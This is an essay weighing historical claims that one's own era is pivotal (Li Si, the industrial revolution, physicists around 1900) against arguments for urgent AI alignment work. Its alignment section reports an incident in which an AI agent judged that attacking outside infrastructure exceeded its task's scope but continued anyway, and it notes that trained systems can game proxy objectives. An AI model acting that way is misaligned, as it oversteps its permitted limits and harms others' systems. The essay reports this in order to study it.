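# Past beliefs that the present is pivotal, and what they imply for urgency about AI alignment

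## What it means to call the present pivotal, and the objection from history

In 2011 the British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in the second volume of *On What Matters*, "We live during the hinge of history." He argued that two centuries of discovery had made the world change faster than ever, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely over the next few centuries, Parfit thought, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and could then spread through the galaxy. The hinge of history hypothesis, as philosophers now call it, is the claim that we live at the most influential time there will ever be, or among the very most influential. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Hinge of history*, the philosopher Toby Ord and the philanthropy researcher Holden Karnofsky have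 also endorsed it, and it is arguably implicit in the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI.

The obvious objection to calling the present pivotal is that people have said the same of their own times before. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) quotes Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin in the third century BC, who urged the king to conquer the other Chinese states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill offers the remark as an example of people overrating the importance of events around them. The example only partly supports his point, because the king did conquer the other states by 221 BC and became the first emperor of China. Li Si may have been wrong that such a chance came only once in 10,000 ages, but he was right that the king had one. Much of the historical record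 is mixed in this way.

### Three kinds of pivotal claim

A pivotal claim here means any claim that the speaker's own time is decisive for a science, for technology or for humanity. People who make such claims differ in what they expect to happen.

A completion claim holds that a science or a great problem is about to be finished, as when the physicist Albert Michelson said in 1894 that most of the main principles of physics were probably already in place. A transformation claim holds that a technology now being built will soon remake society. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make such a claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that advanced AI is likely to drive a century of technological development in less than a decade. A peril claim holds that people now alive will decide whether humanity survives. Irving (2026), who was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security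 Institute, makes one in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and expects human actions over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome.

These claims go wrong in different ways. A completion claim fails when somebody finds something that the supposedly finished science cannot explain. The speaker may have had an accurate view of everything then known, because the mistake is about what nobody had yet examined. Such a claim is fairly easy to check after a few decades by seeing whether the textbooks have changed.

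Transformation claims are more often partly wrong. The technology may arrive forty years late, or arrive on time and change less than people hoped. A forecaster who was badly wrong about the date may have been right about the importance, and grading the claim only as true or false hides that difference. The date matters a great deal to anyone deciding when to start work.

Claims of peril are the hardest to judge. If one had come true in the worst way, nobody would be left to record it, so every such claim on record comes from a world that survived. Survival does not refute a claim like Irving's, because a 50% chance of disaster leaves an equal chance of avoiding it. A warning may also prompt precautions that prevent the disaster, which makes the warning look wrong later.

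So claims of completion, transformation and peril should be counted separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that historians found 40 completion claims, all false, and 10 transformation claims, of which 5 came true. Only 1 in 10 of all the claims came true, but the 5 in 10 rate is much more relevant to judging a new transformation claim. Claims about AI are mostly about transformation and peril, so the example of physicists who thought physics was nearly done is only loosely relevant to them, unless a common habit of mind lies behind all three kinds. One candidate is chronocentrism, the belief that one's own times matter more than others.

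### Alignment and the urgency argument

Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers or users intend. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the concern back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. This is difficult because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out the systems' aims line by line. For example, they may ask people to compare a system's answers and then adjust it towards the answers that people prefer. But the preferences collected this way are only a stand-in for what people want. A system can learn to score well on the stand-in by means its developers would reject, or it can learn an aim that fits theirs during training but leads to different behaviour in a new setting.

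Großmann gives the recent example of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, classed the incident as misalignment. One AI agent wrote that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the intended scope of the task, but that other agents were doing it and the task was impossible. It concluded that the attack should continue.

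The argument that alignment work cannot wait, the urgency argument, has four steps:

1. Advanced AI may come soon.
2. Its arrival may fix much of the future.
3. Alignment work done beforehand changes the outcome.
4. So people should do that work now.

Some people close to the technology hold a very strong form of the first step. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 that he saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *The Problem*, were less precise about the date. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or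 two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades off. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls in *An Alien Mind* spending a night in 2023 absorbing the fact that machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" would arrive within a lifetime. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary on that essay also titled *An Alien Mind*, reads Pachocki as expecting self-improving AI within a few years.

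The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, is more guarded. It says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. That is still enough to support the first step, which is only a claim about what may happen.

For the second step, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a rapid succession of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and the treatment of digital beings. The most extreme cases would be human extinction and value lock-in, an event after which one set of values controls the future indefinitely. The second step is a weaker claim than the hinge of history hypothesis because it involves no comparison with other centuries. Someone who expects the year 3000 to matter even more can accept it.

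The third step gets less attention than it should. Irving defends it by arguing that the basic disagreements about AI will not be resolved until it is too late to change course, so people have to act while still uncertain. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Großmann raises a more basic doubt, arguing that alignment is not a problem anyone can solve once and for all, and that systems that are each well aligned may still do harm together. If that is right, early work remains useful for controlling risk but achieves less than the third step suggests, and the work will have to continue.

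People could also leave the work to later, better machines. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and part of the hope is that AI systems will find the answer while speeding up AI research. In response to plans of this general kind, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that some challenges come before any aligned superintelligence exists to help, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only in advance.

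Other versions divide the argument differently. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises Alex Flint's 2021 version, which has four premises: highly capable AI is likely this century; rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger; profit-driven and uncoordinated deployment adds to the risk; and prudence demands precaution. Flint draws something like the second step from history, which is also the source of the main objection. But the summary includes no equivalent of the third step, so the argument as summarised moves from danger to precaution without a premise that the precautions would work.

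### Where the objection applies

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer applied the historical objection to AI. Copernicus taught astronomers not to assume that the Earth has a special place in the universe, and deBoer wants commentators to assume likewise that they do not live at a special time. He names Yudkowsky, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the futurist Ray Kurzweil among those who break this rule, and asks them to consider how much of their view of the future comes from a need to believe that they are important. He also dismisses the AI of the day as a source of mediocre student essays, but his objection does not depend on that description, which is now out of date.

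What it does depend on is the reliability of the people who assert the first two steps. Nothing in it concerns chips or training methods. The thought is that people of this kind say things of this kind whether or not they are true, so their saying so is weak evidence. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, supplies some reasons to believe it. Present events are more vivid than past or future ones, people who want action on a danger have a motive to overstate it, and the public has often thought new technologies more dangerous than they were. The examples include the train, the bicycle and nuclear power. (Leaded petrol and asbestos would head a list of mistakes in the other direction, which MacAskill does not draw up.)

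The objection has little bearing on the third step, because a false forecast of danger does not show whether early work on a danger does any good. That question has its own record. Even against the first two steps, the objection is strongest when belief rests on testimony. Somebody who accepts the first step because Christiano puts the chance at one in three should care a lot about how similar forecasters have done. Their record should matter less to somebody who relies on measured trends in what AI systems can do, though predicting where a trend will lead also takes judgement.

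### Base rates, false positives and missed cases

How far should a poor record lower one's confidence? The arithmetic is the same as for a medical test. Take 1,000 people, of whom 10 have a disease, and a test that works as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

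If somebody from this group tests positive, the chance that they are ill is 1 in 12, because 9 of the 108 people who test positive are ill.

The *base rate* is how often claims or events of a given kind have turned out true in the past, here 10 in 1,000. The *reference class* is the set of cases that supplies the base rate, here the 1,000 people. The *prior* is the probability one gives to a claim before weighing the evidence, 1 in 100, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards, 1 in 12. The *Bayes factor* is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Ill people test positive 9 times in 10 and healthy people 1 time in 10, so the Bayes factor is 9. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds: 1 to 99 becomes 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is the same as 1 chance in 12. (A footnote in MacAskill's chapter defines the Bayes factor as what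 are really the posterior odds. Here that would give 1 to 11 where the right answer is 9.)

The positive result has raised the chance of illness more than eightfold, but the person is still probably healthy. The 99 wrong alarms, called *false positives*, far outnumber the 9 correct ones because there are so many more healthy people than sick ones.

However, strong evidence can outweigh a low base rate. Scott Alexander (2024), in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, gives the example of a newborn whose prior chance of having been born in Los Angeles is 0.05%, and who then sees the Hollywood sign through the maternity ward window. The newborn should drop the prior and become nearly certain of having been born there. Hardly any baby born elsewhere has that view, so the Bayes factor is very large.

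If the test instead caught only 1 of the 10 ill people, but still raised 99 false alarms among the healthy, 100 people would test positive and 1 of them would be ill. The chance of illness after a positive result would be 1 in 100, the same as before the test. The Bayes factor would fall from 9 to 1, even though the number of false positives hadn't changed. A negative result would be just as uninformative, since 9 of the 900 people who got one would be ill, which is also 1 in 100.

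For pivotal claims, the patient is a period of history, and the test is whether informed people living in it thought it pivotal. A false positive is a period they wrongly thought pivotal, and a missed turning point is a pivotal period they didn't recognize. A collection of embarrassing quotations contains only the 99 false positives. To tell the good test from the useless one, we also need to know how often people in pivotal times noticed. And to judge whether 99 false alarms is many or few, we need to count the ordinary periods in which nobody raised an alarm, which correspond to the 891.

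In a 2019 essay, MacAskill roughly estimates that people at the hinge of history would almost certainly have apparent evidence of it, while people at other times would have such evidence perhaps 1 time in 100, which makes the Bayes factor about 100. The first figure assumes in effect that no turning point goes unnoticed. MacAskill thinks the second is generous to the hypothesis that the present is the hinge, since the rise of Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars might all have looked like the hinge to people living through them. But somebody in 1800 who expected machinery to remake society was right. The industrial revolution is therefore a false positive only for the claim that one's own time is the most influential there will ever be, and it counts as a correct alarm for the more modest claims in the urgency argument.

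## Turning points that people at the time recognised or missed

The industrial revolution is a good test of whether informed people notice a turning point, because the founders of economics lived through its early decades and wrote at length about where the economy was heading. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), the historian E. A. Wrigley points out that Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all thought growth would stop and ruled out the transformation that was taking place. Wrigley adds that an ordinary person in the 1790s knew France was having a revolution and would have been astonished to learn that a more important one was under way in England.

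### Why the classical economists expected growth to end

Smith, Malthus and Ricardo held that all production needs labour, capital and land. Labour and capital can grow, but land is fixed, and in their time nearly everything came from it, including grain, wool and the charcoal used to smelt iron. Farmers could meet extra demand only by ploughing poorer fields or working the good ones harder, and either way each additional worker added less than the one before. The three therefore expected wages and profits to fall until growth stopped, a condition economists call the stationary state. They thought better techniques could delay this but not prevent it. Smith thought that wages and profits in such a country "would probably be very low", and Ricardo wrote in 1817 that the laws of nature would make the condition permanent.

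Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, put a simple version of the mechanism into a formula:

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

Here W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α measures how much production depends on land. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.5. If the number of workers doubles, the wage falls by about 29%, and productivity must rise by about 41% to restore it. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity grew by about 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800, and at that rate a 41% rise takes about 175 years. In the second half of the eighteenth century, the British population was growing fast enough to double in about 90 years, so on these numbers wages would fall.

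Malthus warned in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Real wages stagnated in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, which Bouscasse and colleagues attribute to rapid population growth. So the classical economists had a good theory of every economy up to their time, and the evidence around them still fitted it.

### How coal and machinery removed the limit

In an article on the economics site VoxEU, Wrigley restates the shortage of land as a shortage of energy. Before coal, heat came from burning wood, and most mechanical work came from the muscles of people and animals, who ate what the fields produced. A country could therefore use little more energy than its plants captured in a year. Coal is the remains of plants that grew over millions of years, so mining it provided a huge stock of energy without taking up much land.

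For a long time people used coal only for heat, in places such as houses, salt pans and dye vats. Ironmasters needed decades of trial and error before they could smelt with it, because its impurities spoiled the metal. The steam engine then turned heat into motion, which let coal replace muscle as well as firewood. According to Wrigley, if ironmasters had kept using charcoal, mid-nineteenth-century iron output would have required woodland covering all of Britain.

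Machinery without coal would have met a limit of its own. The early cotton mills ran on water, and *Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British "Cottonopolis"* argues that a shortage of it helped push mill owners towards steam. Wrigley's figures for England and Wales, in petajoules a year, show how little the older sources of energy could grow:

| Decade | Coal | All other sources | Coal's share |
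|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 7 | 58 | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 84 | 85 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 141 | 90 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 409 | 108 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 1,689 | 146 | 92% |

Coal was already the main source of energy when Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, and it supplied about four fifths of all energy by Ricardo's time. Nobody had compiled these figures, but coal was visibly important. By the end of the seventeenth century, the coal trade down the east coast already occupied about half the tonnage of the merchant fleet. The economists knew about coal but had no reason to think that it changed their argument.

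Growth figures might not have helped people at the time much in recognising the Industrial Revolution. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) reports that output per head grew by 0.19% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century, 0.44% in the second half, and 0.74% in the first half of the nineteenth. At 0.44% a year, incomes rise by less than a fifth in forty years. Output per head in England had also grown faster before, by 0.76% a year in the half-century after the Black Death and 0.82% in the second half of the seventeenth century. But the population was shrinking in those periods, which left more land for each person. After 1800, output per head rose this quickly while the population grew by 1.34% a year. That combination was new, but people would have needed decades of good statistics to be sure of it.

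The economists went wrong by treating α, the importance of land in the formula, as a constant. Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity growth did speed up, to about 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860, but they attribute much of the faster growth in output to a fall in the importance of land. If α drops from 0.5 to 0.1, diminishing returns still apply but matter little, because doubling the workforce cuts wages by 7% instead of 29%.

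Coal is probably not the whole explanation. On these estimates, productivity growth began around 1600, long before steam power. *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a review of Wrigley's work in Times Higher Education, objects that an explanation must also cover why English society encouraged markets and invention. Wrigley accepts that law, institutions and science mattered, but he asks the narrower question of why growth did not peter out, as all past experience suggested it would.

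MacAskill measures a time by its influentialness, the expected good that a unit of resources does if someone spends it directly then. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape the whole human future but has no means of knowing it, and says that this person lives at a pivotal time but not an influential one. The late eighteenth century is an awkward case for this measure because it may have been pivotal without being especially influential, since even Smith would not have known what to do with the money. The definition is sensible for a philanthropist choosing when to spend, but a list of the most influential times will tend to leave out turning points that people missed. Anyone asking how often people notice turning points has to add those back.

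### The people who did see a break

Recognition of the Industrial Revolution came about a generation after the classical economists. In 1829 the essayist Thomas Carlyle, in *Signs of the Times*, named the period "the Age of Machinery" and described machines driving craftsmen out of their trades. He also claimed, fairly, that "in the management of external things we excel all other ages", which amounts to calling his own time pivotal. He was not making a forecast, however, since the essay opens with a warning against prophecy and advises readers to attend to "what lies clearly at hand".

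The French economist Adolphe Blanqui wrote of an industrial revolution in 1837, and Friedrich Engels did the same in *Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1845. Engels traced it to the steam engine and cotton machinery of the second half of the previous century, and wrote that its historical importance was "only now beginning to be recognised". By his dating, recognition took between 45 and 95 years.

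All three were right about the transformation, but it was already well advanced when they described it. Engels was worse at predicting what would follow. He forecast an imminent social revolution in England, and later blamed the forecast on "youthful ardour", as an essay from the Circolo Rosselli Milano recounts. Karl Marx also saw that industry had vastly increased the power to produce, but thought most people were condemned to gain little or nothing from it. Living standards then improved, unevenly, for more than a century. Marx and Engels were right in the 1840s that the times were exceptional, but because they were wrong about what was coming, their views would have been little use to someone deciding what to do.

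### Li Si and John Adams

Political turning points should be easier to notice, because someone is usually trying to bring them about. In his speech to the king of Qin, which MacAskill uses as an example of bias, Li Si made several claims, some of which proved more accurate than others.

Li Si promised the king of Qin victory, which came. He also warned that if the king hesitated, the rival lords would recover and form an alliance, and then not even a ruler with the virtues of the legendary Yellow Emperor could annex their lands. Nobody can check that warning, because the king did not hesitate. But Li Si exaggerated when he said such an opportunity came once in "10,000 ages". Qin's dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after unification, the Han dynasty soon reunited the country, and other dynasties did so again after later periods of division, although these later rulers had a precedent that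 the king of Qin lacked.

Li Si may have been biased about the 10,000 ages, though an adviser who wants a king to act may exaggerate without believing it. His practical advice was roughly right, and the imperial system that the king founded lasted, with interruptions, until 1912. MacAskill's example is better evidence that people exaggerate how unique their moment is than that they wrongly think it important. It is also a single case, and probably a favourable one, because advisers to the losing kings may have made similar speeches that were less likely to survive.

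MacAskill's 2019 essay *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* lists past periods that may have been especially influential, from the hunter-gatherer era to the Cold War. It says that in almost every case the people alive knew too little to realise this or do anything about it. In a footnote, MacAskill suggests some of the American founders as an exception. He quotes John Adams, the second president of the United States, as saying that the institutions then being made in America would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and that if they started out wrong, only an accident could return them to the right path.

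This is close to a claim of value lock-in. The constitution drafted in 1787 is still in force after nearly 240 years, which is a long time but far short of the thousands Adams predicted. He seems to have been too pessimistic about correcting a bad start. The constitution protected slavery, and although it took a civil war to undo that mistake, Americans abolished slavery in 1865. Like Li Si, Adams was right that the decisions of his day would matter for a very long time, but he went too far in saying that there would be no second chance.

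### Can anyone know at the time?

In 1965 the philosopher Arthur Danto argued that some descriptions of an event can be given only afterwards. Nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that description depends on how long the fighting lasted. Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened up to the present and can analyse it without limit. On 14 July 1789 the chronicler could have recorded every detail of the storming of the Bastille, but not its significance, which lay in the revolution that followed and in later changes to people's ideas about who may rule.

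Danto's argument shows that witnesses cannot know an event's full significance, but they may still be able to make a good guess. People immediately hailed the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall as historic, and both are still considered so. Finding out how good such guesses usually are would require more evidence than a handful of famous quotations.

*Predicting History* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people recognise important events at the time, using 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and the State Department sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians compiling the official record of US foreign policy selected only 1,723 of them, or 0.09%. The study used that selection as its measure of which cables had proved historically important.

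The researchers scored how important each cable had seemed when it was sent, using 22 of its labels, such as its level of secrecy and whether it was meant for the president or the secretary of state, and weighting them by judgement. They also built an approximation to Danto's chronicler, a machine-learning model that could use the text of the cables as well as the labels. They trained the model on cables from 1973 to 1978, marked to show which ones the historians had chosen, and tested both methods on cables from 1979. For each method they used the cut-off that best balanced catching historic cables against avoiding false alarms.

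| Cables from 1979 | Score from senders' labels | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and chosen by historians | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged, but not chosen | 753 | 173 |
| Chosen, but not flagged | 151 | 141 |
| Neither | 320,733 | 321,313 |

The senders' labels were informative. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned events as important as the Iranian revolution and the SALT II arms control treaty. A cable flagged by its score in 1979 was about 42 times as likely as a random one to enter the official record. Yet only 17 of the 770 flagged cables (about 2%) entered it, and the score missed 90% of the cables the historians wanted.

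As with the medical test, most of the false alarms occur because historic cables are rare. The score wrongly flagged only about 1 ordinary cable in 430, but there were more than 1,900 ordinary cables for every historic one. If the same rule were applied to 168 historic cables and 168 ordinary ones, it would still catch 17 historic cables and raise, on average, less than one false alarm.

Matthew Connelly, a historian on the team, told Scientific American that there is "a kind of narcissism of the present". He may well be right, but these numbers can be explained without it. Turning points on the largest scale are even rarer than historic cables. Wrigley counts only two such transformations since people lived as hunter-gatherers, the adoption of farming and the industrial revolution.

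The trained model did better, with 27 of its 200 choices correct. That may understate its performance, because another 83 choices dealt with the same subjects as the correct ones, and historians had no reason to print every cable about the same negotiation. If those count as successes, more than half of its choices were good. But it missed most of the cables that mattered. One of them, which it ranked near the bottom, was part of a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. The cable was unclassified and looked like routine administration, but scholars now see in it an important moment in the history of gay rights.

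Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was substantively right, but they reject the view that historical significance is entirely unpredictable. Their percentages do not transfer directly to claims about whole eras. A diplomat who marked a cable secret and urgent meant that somebody should read it that day, not that historians would later care about it, and many of the highest-scoring false alarms reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders that had little effect. The historians' choices also reflect their own interests. A claim that a technology will make most people richer, or kill them, is about physical events, so whether it comes true depends much less on later opinion.

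## Physics declared nearly complete, 1874–1905

Late nineteenth-century physicists made the best-known claims that a science was nearly complete, and writers still cite them when somebody announces that a subject is finished. In the usual story, leading physicists declared that only more precise measurement remained, and relativity and quantum theory then overturned their science within a few years. The upheaval did happen, but the quotations are less reliable, and one of the most popular has no known source.

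### Who said what

In 1874 the sixteen-year-old Max Planck enrolled at the University of Munich and asked the physics professor Philipp von Jolly about the subject's prospects. Planck recalled in *Vorträge und Erinnerungen* (1949) that von Jolly described physics as a nearly mature science, with the law of conservation of energy as its crowning achievement, that would soon take its final form. There might be a speck of dust or a bubble left to examine in some corner, he said, but the system as a whole was fairly secure, and theoretical physics was approaching the completeness that geometry had had for centuries.

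Planck told this story in Munich on 1 December 1924, in a lecture that opened with how thoroughly and unexpectedly physics had changed in fifty years. He had started much of that change himself, and a complacent professor was a good starting point for describing it. Von Jolly may well have said something similar, but the words are Planck's, from half a century later. Other versions are harsher. In the biographical dictionary entry *Planck Max Karl Ernst Ludwig*, von Jolly tries to persuade Planck that nothing essentially new remains to be discovered, and the physicist Steven Weinberg wrote that von Jolly urged Planck not to study science.

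There is better evidence that the opinion was circulating. In 1871 James Clerk Maxwell, whose theory united electricity, magnetism and light, told an audience at Cambridge that people seemed to think physicists would soon have only the next decimal place to measure. Maxwell raised the opinion in order to reject it, as the full passage shows (reprinted in *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud*, Montambaux 2026). He said that careful measurement had repeatedly led to new fields of research.

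In *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, an address at the University of Chicago on 2 July 1894, Albert Michelson said it was probable that "most of the grand underlying principles" of physics were firmly established, and that further advances would come chiefly from applying them rigorously. Popular versions omit the start of his sentence, where he warned that it is "never safe to affirm" that the future holds no marvels more astonishing than those of the past. He added that an unnamed "eminent physicist" expected the future truths of physics to be found in the sixth decimal place. Michelson had a motive for saying that the future lay in precise measurement, because it was his speciality and he was helping to open a laboratory.

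By 1903 Michelson was more confident. In a book on light waves, he wrote that physicists had already discovered all the more important fundamental laws, and that the chance of new discoveries ever supplanting them was "exceedingly remote". He still expected apparent exceptions to the laws, but thought these would almost always lead to additional facts and laws without overturning the old ones.

The boldest claim, "There is nothing new to be discovered in physics now", is attributed to the British physicist Lord Kelvin. Passon (2021), in *Kelvin's clouds*, reports that it appears neither in the 1900 lecture usually cited as its source nor in anything else Kelvin wrote. It may be a garbled version of Michelson's sentence from 1903. Passon also checked thirteen accounts of the lecture in popular books and textbooks and found mistakes in every one.

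In the lecture he actually gave in London on 27 April 1900, Kelvin described two clouds that obscured the theory that heat and light are forms of motion (*Nineteenth century clouds over the dynamical theory of heat and light*, Kelvin, 1901). He did not call them small or say that physics was finished.

| Statement | Made | Written down | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell at Cambridge | 1871 | 1871 | A report of the belief, and a rejection of it |
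| Von Jolly to Planck | 1874 | 1924 | A completion claim, as Planck remembered it |
| Michelson at Chicago | 1894 | 1894 | A hedged completion claim |
| Robert Millikan's flatmates | 1894 | Later | Teasing of a physics student for choosing a "dead subject" |
| Kelvin in London | 1900 | 1901 | An account of two unsolved problems |
| Michelson in his book | 1903 | 1903 | A firmer completion claim |
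| "Nothing new to be discovered" | Unknown | In circulation by the late 1940s | A saying with no known source |

Of the claims that physics was nearly complete, only Michelson's two were certainly made by a physicist at the time. Millikan's flatmates studied medicine and the social sciences, so his recollection of their views is evidence of how physics looked to outsiders.

### The problems physicists could already see

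Kelvin's first cloud concerned the ether, a substance that physicists believed filled all space. Sound needs air to travel through, and light, being a wave, seemed to need something too. The Earth moves round the sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so an ether at rest should stream past it like wind past a moving train. In July 1887 Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect this stream in a basement in Cleveland, Ohio.

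Michelson and Morley split a beam of light in two, sent the halves out and back at right angles to each other, and recombined them. A beam that travels against the ether stream and returns with it should lose more time on the slow leg than it gains on the fast one, so its round trip should take longer than an equal trip across the stream. The expected difference is a fraction of about v²/2c², where v is the Earth's speed (30 kilometres a second) and c is the speed of light (300,000 kilometres a second). This comes to one part in 200 million, which is enough to put the returning light waves measurably out of step, but they did not find the expected effect.

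According to the American Physical Society, the result dismayed physicists. But many of them paid it little attention, because at about the same time Heinrich Hertz produced the electromagnetic waves that Maxwell's theory predicted, and these also seemed to need an ether.

Kelvin took this cloud seriously. In his own ether theory, the Earth could pass freely through the ether because the two could occupy the same space. The theory explained the known effect of the Earth's motion on the apparent positions of the stars, but it required a stream of ether past the Earth, which Michelson and Morley had failed to find. Kelvin could see no flaw in their experiment. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz had each suggested that moving objects shrink slightly along their direction of motion, by just enough to hide the stream. Kelvin thought the suggestion brilliant, but he still called the cloud "very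 dense".

His second cloud concerned the specific heat of gases, which is the amount of heat it takes to warm a fixed quantity of gas by one degree. Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann had argued that a gas shares its energy equally, on average, among all the independent ways its molecules can hold energy, a rule called equipartition. The specific heat, measured in units of half the gas constant, should then equal the number of these ways.

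A single atom has three ways to hold energy, because it can move in three directions, and gases of single atoms, such as argon, have a specific heat of about 3. A molecule of two atoms has seven: three for movement, two for rotation, and two for vibration along the line joining the atoms. But the measured specific heat of such gases is about 5, not 7. Kelvin compared a different quantity, which experimenters can work out from the speed of sound and which, under equipartition, equals 2 divided by the number of ways. It should be at most 0.2857 for a gas of two-atom molecules, but it is about 0.406 for air. He wrote that this was enough to "absolutely disprove" the rule.

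Maxwell had told chemists in 1875 that this problem was the greatest difficulty the molecular theory had yet faced. Even argon was hard to explain, because the many separate colours in its light suggested internal vibrations, which should have absorbed some of the heat.

Kelvin proposed to drop the rule. His assistant William Anderson calculated the results of more than 5,000 simulated collisions, drawing some of the random numbers from shuffled cards, and Kelvin took the results as further evidence against the rule. Lord Rayleigh, whom Kelvin quotes, thought the difficulty lay in "general dynamics", meaning the laws of motion themselves, and he was closer to the truth.

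Montambaux calls Kelvin's lecture visionary. Kelvin did choose the right problems, but he expected to solve the second by giving up one theorem and keeping the mechanics behind it. Passon notes that by then Kelvin's colleagues saw him as the last prominent believer in a mechanical picture of the world.

Black-body radiation became a serious problem only after the lecture, though twelve of Passon's thirteen accounts wrongly include it there. A hot object glows, and Gustav Kirchhoff had realised in 1859 that if the object absorbs all the light that falls on it, the mixture of colours it emits depends only on its temperature. He left others to find the formula, and in 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed one that fitted the measurements of the time very well.

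In June 1900 Rayleigh applied equipartition to the radiation in a closed box, which implied that every possible vibration of the light should have an average energy of kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. But light has no maximum frequency, and the number of possible vibrations grows with the square of the frequency, so the total energy would be infinite. Rayleigh saw this and suggested that his result held only at low frequencies.

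### From X-rays to Einstein

Michelson's 1894 forecast soon looked doubtful. On 8 November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen accidentally discovered X-rays, which pass through black paper and flesh. A few months later Henri Becquerel found that uranium also gives off penetrating rays, and in 1898 Marie and Pierre Curie discovered two far more radioactive elements, polonium and radium.

Cathode rays, which stream through glass tubes with most of the air pumped out, had puzzled physicists since von Jolly's day. In 1897 J. J. Thomson concluded that they consist of particles, the electrons, which he took to be about 1,000 times lighter than a hydrogen atom. By 1902 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy were arguing that radioactive atoms turn into atoms of other elements, and experimenters soon found that this process releases a great deal of energy, whose source nobody could identify.

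Theorists had anticipated the electron, but X-rays and radioactivity were complete surprises (Kragh 2012, *A Sense of Crisis*). Physicists also announced new rays that did not exist. René Blondlot reported "N-rays" in 1903, and dozens of physicists studied them. Some reported that the human nervous system emitted them. By 1905, most agreed that N-rays did not exist. A physicist who doubted reports of a revolution in those years would sometimes have been right.

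Planck's contribution began with a discrepancy in measurements. In the summer of 1900, experimenters in Berlin confirmed that Wien's formula failed at low frequencies. Planck heard this from one of them, Heinrich Rubens, over a Sunday meal on 7 October, and he presented a better formula on 19 October. On 14 December he gave a derivation, in which matter and radiation exchange energy in units of hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant of nature. In place of kT, the average energy of a vibration becomes

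E = hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

When hν is a tenth of kT, this comes to 95% of kT, so equipartition nearly holds. When hν is ten times kT, it comes to only 0.05% of kT, because a single unit of energy is far more than the heat usually supplies and the vibration rarely gets any. This is why the energies at high frequencies don't add up to infinity.

Einstein applied the same idea to vibrating atoms in 1907, and it removed Kelvin's second cloud as well. The smallest unit of energy that can make a two-atom molecule vibrate is too large for ordinary temperatures to supply, so the molecule holds energy in only five of its seven possible ways. This matches the measured specific heat.

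Planck's paper of December 1900 is an example of a missed turning point. Montambaux finds little sign that it had any immediate impact, and historians still disagree about whether Planck then believed that energy comes in separate units. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light itself consists of such units, called light quanta. This explained why the energy of the electrons that light knocks out of a metal depends on the light's frequency and not on its brightness. Yet in 1911, when leading physicists met in Brussels to discuss the new theory, Planck set light quanta aside as too undeveloped, and Rayleigh wrote that he found it hard to accept units of energy as an accurate picture of reality.

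Special relativity, which Einstein also published in 1905, removed the first cloud. It starts from the principle that light has the same speed for every observer in steady motion. Observers moving relative to one another therefore disagree about lengths and times, and the theory needs no ether. It predicts the Michelson–Morley result, though according to Passon the experiment was not essential in leading Einstein to the theory. Einstein also suggested that radioactive atoms get their energy by losing mass, but few people listened.

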